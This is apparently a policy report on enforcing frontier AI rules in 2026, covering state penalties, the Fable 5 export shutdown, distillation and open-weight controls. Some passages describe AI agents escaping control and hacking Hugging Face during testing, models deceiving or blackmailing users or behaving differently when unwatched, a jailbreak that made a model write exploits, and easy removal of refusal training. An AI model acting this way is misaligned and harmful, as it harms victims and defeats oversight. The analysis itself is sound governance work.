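There seems to have been no public penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and that the attorney general's office would not confirm any investigation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. A company that can be fined for breaking its own plan has a reason to write a vague one. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

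States have turned to general laws on business conduct instead. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under unfair competition and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

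Alabama is also investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it.

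These older laws are purely actor-based. They apply to any business that deceives or endangers people, regardless of its compute, revenue or spending, so a developer can't escape them by training smaller models or forming subsidiaries. They are also slow and uncertain. California filed its suit four months after the incident became public, and the state will have to persuade a court that testing an AI model can be a public nuisance. A company could not have learned from these laws beforehand how to run its tests.

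### What the fines deter

A penalty deters a company that looks only at average gains and losses when *p* × *F*, the chance of punishment times the fine, exceeds its gain *g*. In the earlier invented example, a developer saved $40 million by skipping a safety test and had a 20 per cent chance of punishment. Suppose the developer had promised that test in its published framework. A 20 per cent chance of a single $1 million fine would cost it $200,000 on average. Even if punishment were certain, California would have to prove at least 41 separate violations for the fines to exceed the gain. New York would have to prove at least 15, because its fines rise to $3 million after the first violation. At a 20 per cent chance of punishment, California would need at least 201 violations and New York at least 68.

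The European Union's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover grows with the company. For a company with turnover *T*, large enough for the percentage to apply, the condition becomes

*p* × 0.03 × *T* > *g*

With the same gain and the same 20 per cent chance, the fine deters once turnover exceeds about $6.7 billion. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million, so its expected fine is $120 million, three times what it saved. In New York, the same company could be fined at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.005 per cent of its turnover. These figures assume that the authority imposes the maximum fine, which regulators seldom do.

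Fines set as a percentage of turnover, like revenue triggers, work poorly for companies with large funding but little revenue. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales would face the EU's fixed alternative of €15 million, which is too little to deter it even if punishment is certain. A fine based on spending or total assets would work better.

The unfair competition law that California invoked against OpenAI allows only $2,500 per violation, according to a list of penalties from the California Attorney General. How the court counts violations therefore matters far more than the amount. It would take 80,000 violations to deter the developer in the example, which is a lot if each unsafe test counts as one and very few if each misled customer does. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it complains of. Losing the gain as well as paying a fine changes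 the condition to

*p* × (*F* + *g*) > *g*

In the example, the fine then needs to exceed $160 million instead of $200 million. Taking away the profit is not a deterrent by itself unless punishment is certain, because a company that keeps its gain four times out of five still profits on average.

The low fines matter most for the duty to report. OpenAI disclosed the incident without a clear legal duty, and then faced subpoenas, several state investigations and a lawsuit. Suppose another developer has a similar incident next year that does fall under the law, and expects disclosure to cost it $50 million in legal fees and lost business. If it hides the incident, it risks a fine of $1 million in California, which adds almost no incentive to report. Some companies will report anyway, out of principle or for fear that an employee or the victim will talk, and SB 53 protects employees who report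 certain risks.

New York's act leaves all existing legal remedies in place, so a court could order a developer to pay damages for harm on top of any fine. That offers some protection if the developer can pay. But when a developer breaches a duty that matters because it applies before any harm, such as running a test or reporting a near miss, there may be nobody with a loss to sue over.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

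The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. Members of Congress have made three major proposals, but none had passed by early December 2026. According to a Transformer report that month, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

These proposals differ in when the government steps in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so its main trigger is a model's planned release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Those duties depend on what the company is doing, whether or not it plans a release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety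 standards, so its main threat to developers is the regulator's power to block a model.

A rule requiring approval before release would not by itself have covered the model behind the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Government evaluators inside the company might have seen the alert of 27 June and questioned the decision to continue. They would also reduce the authority's dependence on the company's own account, the largest weakness of the state laws. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and the government would have to find evaluators who understand the work and don't soon leave to join the companies they watch.

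President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, and in 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state safety laws. His administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 he and senior figures from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". Reuters reported in December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards were due by 31 January 2027.

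The accord applies to a company once it signs, with no threshold for computing operations or dollars. It covers everything the signatory has promised to control, including models used only inside the company. But it does not bind companies that have not signed, and it sets no penalty for signatories that break their promises, though a state might impose one. California's suit rests partly on the claim that OpenAI did not keep its public assurances about safety. A broken promise to hire an auditor by 31 December would be much easier for a prosecutor to prove.

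## Hosted models: controlling access and holding users responsible

California took four months to bring OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face incident. A month before that incident, the federal government had cut off all customers worldwide from two Anthropic models within hours. It could act that fast because both models were hosted, which meant that Anthropic held the weights and its staff could switch off access.

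### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that wanted it to defend software against attack. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like help with hacking.

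Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused.

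At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). (Spencer Fane is a law firm that sued over the order on behalf of one of Anthropic's customers.)

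*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off all Fable 5 users, including American citizens, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available. Even the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4*.

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

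By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply computing power for government research.

The two sides never agreed on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that finding is right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

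Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties had already requested the technical evidence and asked whether the department had tested other models by the same standard.

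### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he gave. The first is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows the department to require a licence where an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing this, but knows of no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreigner.

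It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. Export law fits weights best, because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights never reach its customers, so a control on weights would mostly affect the developer's foreign employees. An output might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build or use another controlled item. Lutnick's letter, though, named the two models and no particular outputs.

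The bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting somebody use software remotely is not an export. But export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The government could argue that access amounts to release because a customer can distil the model, training a copy on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a good reply. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, letting a customer question a model shouldn't count as a release just because the customer could distil it.

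No court has settled the point. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. WilmerHale's doubts about the November rule on rented chips apply more strongly here, since only text crosses the border.

The weak legal basis made little practical difference, because Anthropic complied the same evening. It would have risked criminal charges by waiting for a judge, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The order also put pressure on other developers. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme.

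### Fast but imprecise

The directive easily passes most of the six tests of enforceability. The government knew which company ran the models, had jurisdiction over it and could make it stop the activity the same day, without having to find any users.

The order was imprecise in two ways. First, it separated people by nationality, which an online service seldom knows. Blocking by location is technically easier, as ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* notes, because a connection usually gives some indication of where it comes from, but it doesn't show whether a user in Ohio holds a French passport. Second, the order removed the whole model because of one way of misusing it. The eventual remedy was a filter for that technique, which took less than three weeks to build.

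Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies. An order could have required the filter by a deadline and limited Fable 5 to known customers until then. Officials would need a way to rank jailbreaks to choose between such an order and a shutdown. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Developers shouldn't be the only ones to set the scores, since they could lose a product if a jailbreak scores high.

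CEPA, a think tank, argues that the shutdown deprived cyber defenders, whom the government wanted to help, of their tools. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands responded that access to frontier models was now critical infrastructure that they needed to control better. Competitors used the shutdown to promote alternatives. According to Lawfare, the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model without "the risk of export controls", and the American contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Each shutdown therefore gives customers a reason to choose a model that Washington cannot switch off, which will make the next order less effective.

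The order also did little to slow development. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, thought it had probably sped development up slightly by freeing resources. Mowshowitz thought it had slowed Anthropic somewhat, but only during a brief period when the company could not use Mythos 5 internally to train its successor. He also warned that a developer that expects trouble on release may keep its best model for internal use. The following month, OpenAI's unreleased prototype broke into Hugging Face, and no restriction on customers' access would have prevented that.

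### Controls on the weights themselves

The US government had earlier tried to control weights directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, covered chips and also put the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations on the export control list. A company would have needed permission to send those weights abroad, for example to install its model in a foreign data centre.

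A licence requirement for weights covers the one transfer that a government cannot undo, since a foreign company that has the file can keep using it after the US government changes its policy. The requirement can't stop theft, doesn't affect customers who only send questions to the model, and would not have helped against the Fable 5 jailbreak.

China proposed weight controls of its own on 16 October 2026, as part of a draft covering 23 AI technologies. A developer would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights and unpublished source code, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

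- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

In practice, the parameter count may matter more than the compute threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and that the largest training runs took about 2 × 10^25. Four models had at least 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers, who are short of computing power, often build very large models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so these models take little compute to train for their size. But a developer could avoid the parameter threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion. The ranking condition is harder to design around, but it doesn't specify a ranking body, and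 a developer can't know a model's rank before testing it.

The draft treats the same model differently depending on how people abroad access it. The table is based on The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

| What the developer does | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
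| Lets foreign customers use the model through an app, website or online service | No licence |
| Installs the model on foreign infrastructure that it owns | An export, but the licence could be automatic |
| Licenses the weights to a foreign company | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

China's commerce ministry says its controls on frontier models are meant to protect national security and prevent misuse. ChinaTalk thinks they mainly protect intellectual property, which would explain the exemption for online services, since foreign customers who use a model through a website never see its weights or code. A ministry worried mainly about foreign hackers would have had less reason to exempt these services.

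Customs officers can't intercept a file sent over the internet, so China will depend on what its developers report. Since 16 October, developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and they must judge for themselves whether some transfers count. The licensing rules were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But Beijing has a lot of power over these companies. When Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Registration now also covers technology whose owner comes under foreign control.

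Controls on weights miss much of what makes a model valuable. Just Security points out that a foreign user could try to get missile-guidance code from an American model through its ordinary website, without obtaining the weights. Stopping that user depends on what the provider knows about its customers.

### Customers with the right papers

A provider can ask a customer for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document, and can see the network address behind each request. It can ask a business for its registration papers and the names of its owners. These checks work reasonably well against people who don't try to hide. But a customer can route traffic through another country or open accounts in other people's names, and some customers can pass the checks without lying.

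OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but that list restricts what the Pentagon may buy, and American export law did not prohibit selling AI services to the subsidiaries. An identity check would not have prevented the sales, because the subsidiaries had not misrepresented who they were.

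The chip rules are stricter. If one of these subsidiaries ordered advanced chips, the bureau would check who ultimately owned it and would presume that it should refuse. Congress could apply the same ownership test to frontier models. The test should be fairly easy to enforce for large business customers, since they sign contracts and the sellers are a few American companies with auditors. It would be much harder to apply to individuals who pay by credit card.

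For now, each provider makes its own rules. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong but bans distillation. OpenAI blocks mainland China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections. Anthropic also limits access in mainland China and Hong Kong, and has reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries. A customer refused by one provider can try another. Kraakman's third condition for gatekeepers, that wrongdoers have no good alternative, is therefore met only if the providers adopt similar rules or the law imposes them.

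### Twenty-six questions a day

Other customers lie about who they are. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI laboratory of distilling Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) reports that the accounts generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June and concentrated on abilities such as software engineering and long tasks.

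That comes to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send as many. If the operators spread the work evenly, no single account would have looked suspicious, and Anthropic could have found the campaign only by comparing accounts, for example by their payment details, timing or questions. The operators also used proxy networks to hide where the traffic came from, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of biggest Claude cloning attempt, seeks tougher US action*.

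These are one company's allegations against a competitor. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to give details, and Alibaba had not responded publicly when the letter came to light. If the allegations are true, detection came too late to matter much, because closing the 25,000 accounts can't take back the 28.8 million answers already given.

Public accusation doesn't seem to deter developers either. In February 2026 Anthropic had accused three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts. For a developer who risks losing only some fake accounts, the punishment (Becker's *F*) is close to zero, so it would not outweigh the gain even if detection were certain.

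Anthropic has asked Congress for penalties that would cut offenders off from American models, chips and overseas data centres. Republic World's *Why Anthropic Accused Alibaba Of Illegally Accessing Claude AI Model* reported that two senators, Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim, planned an amendment to blacklist or sanction Chinese companies that improperly use American models' outputs for training. Such a penalty could hurt Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and which has a large business abroad. The government would first have to prove the company was behind accounts opened under false names. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share information about distillation attempts, which should help, although Anthropic believes antitrust rules limit how much they can tell one another.

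The Atlantic Council compares this to the market for spyware, software that secretly monitors someone's phone or computer. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which restricts exports of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. Some countries never joined and others enforced it loosely, so vendors set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest. QuaDream, a vendor restricted by Israel's export controls, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council recommends tracing ownership through the whole chain of resellers and customers, tracking executives who move to new companies, and getting allies to adopt the same rules.

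The comparison with spyware fits the buyers of frontier AI better than the sellers. Spyware vendors were trying to escape control and could move a small business to another country, where the government they had left could not make them check ownership. It can make OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do so, because they are large American companies that can't easily leave and they say they want to keep distillers out. The comparison will fit the sellers better if Chinese developers offer equally capable hosted models, because a customer refused by an American company could then buy from a Chinese one.

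### Punishing harmful use

A government can punish harmful uses of a model instead of restricting who may use it. Many harmful uses, including identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, are already crimes, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. The law against fraud doesn't rely on a compute threshold, so it doesn't go out of date when training methods improve. It applies equally to small and large models, and it places no duty on researchers who harm nobody. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* makes the general case for this approach, arguing that AI resembles malware more than uranium because it is most dangerous where people use it.

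Hosted models make such laws easier to enforce, because the provider has a record of each account's requests. Anthropic required that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks, though it admitted that the policy hurt its standing with customers. A model provider can act as what Kraakman calls a chaperone, someone who knows a client over time and influences what the client does.

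Even a provider that monitors requests often can't tell what they are for. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak behind the June order essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which is also what a defender would ask. Anthropic therefore set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users complained.

The large number of users makes this worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has 200 million users, of whom 2,000 intend serious harm. A monitoring system catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It therefore flags 1,900 dangerous people and about 200,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. The provider can reasonably block a request on evidence that weak, but the police can't arrest somebody on it.

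Deterrence also depends on what the offender stands to lose. A fraudster who gains $50,000 and has a 2 per cent chance of punishment would be deterred only by a fine above $2.5 million, which few fraudsters could pay. The threat of prison can deter fraudsters who could not pay such a fine. It is a poor safeguard against somebody who uses a model to build a biological weapon, because the harm may be enormous and permanent before any trial begins, and an attacker who expects to die has no reason to fear a sentence. Criminal law can also punish preparations, but only if somebody notices them in time. For harms of this kind, a rule has to stop the user from getting dangerous help, and with a hosted model the provider is the one who can do that.

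### Duties on businesses that use AI

Texas's HB 1709, as first drafted, regulated use more broadly. It required risk plans and impact assessments for so many minor choices that, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, the requirement might have applied to an employer that used a language model to help write a job description. Legislators actively considered the bill until mid-March 2025, and at least a dozen other states had proposals with the same basic framework.

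With so many covered uses, an authority could have checked only a tiny fraction. Careful companies would have paid for the paperwork, while careless ones would have run little risk of being caught. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such duties to move decisions about AI up to senior management. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who finds that the economic benefits of a general technology come largely from many people trying it out in their own work.

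Their more basic objection is that businesses using AI may lack the knowledge such rules require. HB 1709 would have made businesses answer technical questions about AI systems that expert researchers might struggle with. A business that rents a hosted model has neither the weights nor the training data. If the model learned during training to deceive people, the business will probably not find out by using it, and may itself be deceived. A rule on use makes little sense when a model blackmails or defrauds its own user, because the rule could punish only the victim.

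A narrower duty would be easier to defend. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that impact assessments may be reasonable when a bank or insurer lets AI decide on loans or health claims. Financial regulators already inspect banks, and rejected applicants at least know they were rejected and can complain. The bank also has records of who applied, whom it refused and whether an employee reviewed the result, so it can check whether its software turns down too many qualified applicants from one group. But only the developer, or an outside evaluator with similar access, can find out whether the model behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching.

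## Open-weight models: rules once anyone can hold a copy

The US government could cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 in an evening because only Anthropic held the weights. No government can do that to Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published the following month. Copying the file takes only storage and bandwidth, and nobody can recall the copies. They run without contacting Moonshot, so the company has no record of what people do with them. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's open letter defending such releases, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

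One leaked copy has the same effect as publication. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept spreading.

### The decision to publish

The six tests of enforceability give very different results before and after release.

| Test | Before release | After release |
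|---|---|---|
| Detect a breach | Inspectors can test the model and read the developer's records | A private copy leaves no log that outsiders can see |
| Trace it to someone | The developer is known | An attack seldom shows which model helped, or who ran it |
| Reach that person | The developer's own government can | Users may be in any country |
| Punish enough to matter | The developer has assets and a business to lose | Many users have neither |
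| Stop or reverse it | The developer keeps the weights | Nobody can delete every copy |
| Prevent evasion | The developer would have to move abroad or leak its own model | A user can rename the file or download it elsewhere |

The decision to publish a model's weights is therefore the last point at which a rule can pass all six tests. Even then, the government making the rule must have power over the developer, as the US does over Amazon and China does over Moonshot.

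Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before the promised date, reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, though the network had no active defenders. Neither institute could order Moonshot to wait, and it released the weights in late July.

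Moonshot left a similar gap of about 12 days for the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A law could require a gap long enough for proper tests and include a power to stop the release if the model fails them.

### The open models of 2026

K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November, ranked first among open models and 13th overall in Agent Arena, which ranks models using real users' sessions, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Its main Chinese rivals are Zhipu's GLM series and DeepSeek's models. The Paris company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October, and Amazon released those of Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion, on 1 December. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 46.6 and Ergo 38, the two highest scores among open models, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering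 as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026).

Estimates of how far open models trail hosted ones depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in general ability for the first part of 2026, and of six to seven months in hacking as of October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure may be more accurate.

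Half a year is a reasonable central estimate of how far open-weight models trail hosted ones. That estimate compares only released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. The gap can also be wider on particular skills. In a test on 41 software flaws, the best hosted models gained full control of the target 20 times on average, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 never did.

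Restricting hosted models can delay attackers until open models catch up. In the meantime, defenders can use the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI agrees, but warns that its measurements don't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that hosted models made in April 2026. Open models are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each.

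### What it takes to run a copy

The chips that run a model have to hold its weights in memory. The minimum is roughly

*M* = *P* × *b* / 8

where *M* is the memory in bytes, *P* is the number of parameters and *b* is the number of bits that store each one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them at 4 bits, so *M* is about 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes. The actual file is 1,561 gigabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron (2026). No home computer has that much graphics memory. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips do, and Spheron was renting eight for about $54 an hour in November, or $39,000 a month. Ergo needs only four chips of the same generation, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

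K3 also runs on older chips. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a working installation on 16 H200s. On 28 July, Hyperstack, another cloud company, had K3 answering questions on 32 rented H100s eleven minutes after starting the software.

Export controls can't do much about clusters this small. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is equivalent to about 750 H100s, enough for 23 copies of K3 at 32 chips each. An attacker needs only one copy, and smugglers can move 32 chips in a few crates. Chip controls can still keep a company from serving millions of customers.

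Because of the hardware requirement, most people who want to use a model of this size will pay a company that already runs it, and that company can log and filter their requests as Anthropic does. But a customer can also rent chips and install the model themselves, in which case the cloud company sees an ordinary order for eight chips and none of the requests. The hardware barrier also will not last. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

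### The developer before release

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying information to companies that build on their models, and appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, and its provider then has the same duties as the provider of a hosted model.

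Open models have often stayed below the European compute threshold for that tier, which is 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, although Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. On these estimates, the European presumption would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, despite their similar scores. Newer models are more likely to cross the threshold. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so it passes 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens of training. Ergo uses 55 billion and passes it after about 30 trillion.

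The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but if the weights are open, this removes only the official download. Its power to demand tests and safeguards beforehand is more useful. American states have less power over open models, because the largest known Chinese training runs are well below the 10^26-operation threshold in California's and New York's laws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for testing new models does not cover open ones.

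### Platforms, hosts and people who modify models

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, which had more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Nobody could examine them all, but few are as large as K3. A platform could ask for a safety report before it accepts a very large model, and remove versions advertised as having no safeguards. These steps would hinder casual misuse but would not stop a determined user, who can download 1,561 gigabytes in three and a half hours on a one-gigabit connection and post the file somewhere else. Platforms therefore don't meet Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers have no good alternative.

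It comes closer to holding for commercial hosts, who need expensive hardware, paying customers and a bank account. They are also willing to set terms, as NVIDIA (2026) does by offering Kimi K3 under its own terms of service. Ansari found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict running models. But this holds only if the host cooperates and the user is not very skilled, and none of the methods is adequate against a state that runs its own copy. A duty also has to bind every host, as with identity checks on hosted models.

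The Commission's one-third rule does not cover people who remove a model's safeguards, because that takes negligible computing. A rule could instead prohibit distributing a version altered to help with weapons or attacks, however little computing the alteration took. Such a rule would work against companies and people who publish under their own names. EU product liability law also reaches businesses that deploy a modified model, but not an anonymous uploader.

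Criminal law applies to users of open models as it does to anyone else, but the police don't have a provider's logs to work from. They have to find the offender by other means, and the computer they seize may no longer hold a record of the offence.

### What licences have achieved

Developers attach licences to published weights, and the main effect so far has been commercial. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and, with its affiliates, takes in over $20 million in a year. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. The licence's only rule on misuse is that users must obey the law. *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Amazon set the same $20 million limit for Ergo and added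 an acceptable use policy.

Moonshot can enforce terms like these against a large host, which it can identify and sue. The European Commission's guidelines do not treat a licence as open-source if it requires some commercial users to obtain a separate licence, so neither Kimi K3 nor Ergo seems to qualify for the open-source exemption.

Safety terms in licences have a poor record. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on one of them. Meta said the use was unauthorised but could do little else. A licence lets the developer sue, but like any other enforcer, the developer has to find out about the breach and reach the person responsible.

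### Safeguards in the weights

Once a model's weights are published, whoever runs a copy decides whether to use the filters that surrounded the hosted version. The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests. AISI reports that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily, and that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open models. Gomes, reviewing research up to 2025, reports that a very small amount of further training can remove refusals at almost no cost.

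Gomes rightly adds that the same attack worked on a hosted model whose developer let customers fine-tune it. He concludes that restricting open weights deals with only part of the problem. But a hosting company can inspect a customer's training data, test the altered model or stop offering fine-tuning, and nobody has those options once the weights are published.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer, because the user has to teach the model something it never learned. In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI found that models trained without certain biological texts withstood much more retraining than models that only refused. The filtered models could still use the information if a user included it in a request.

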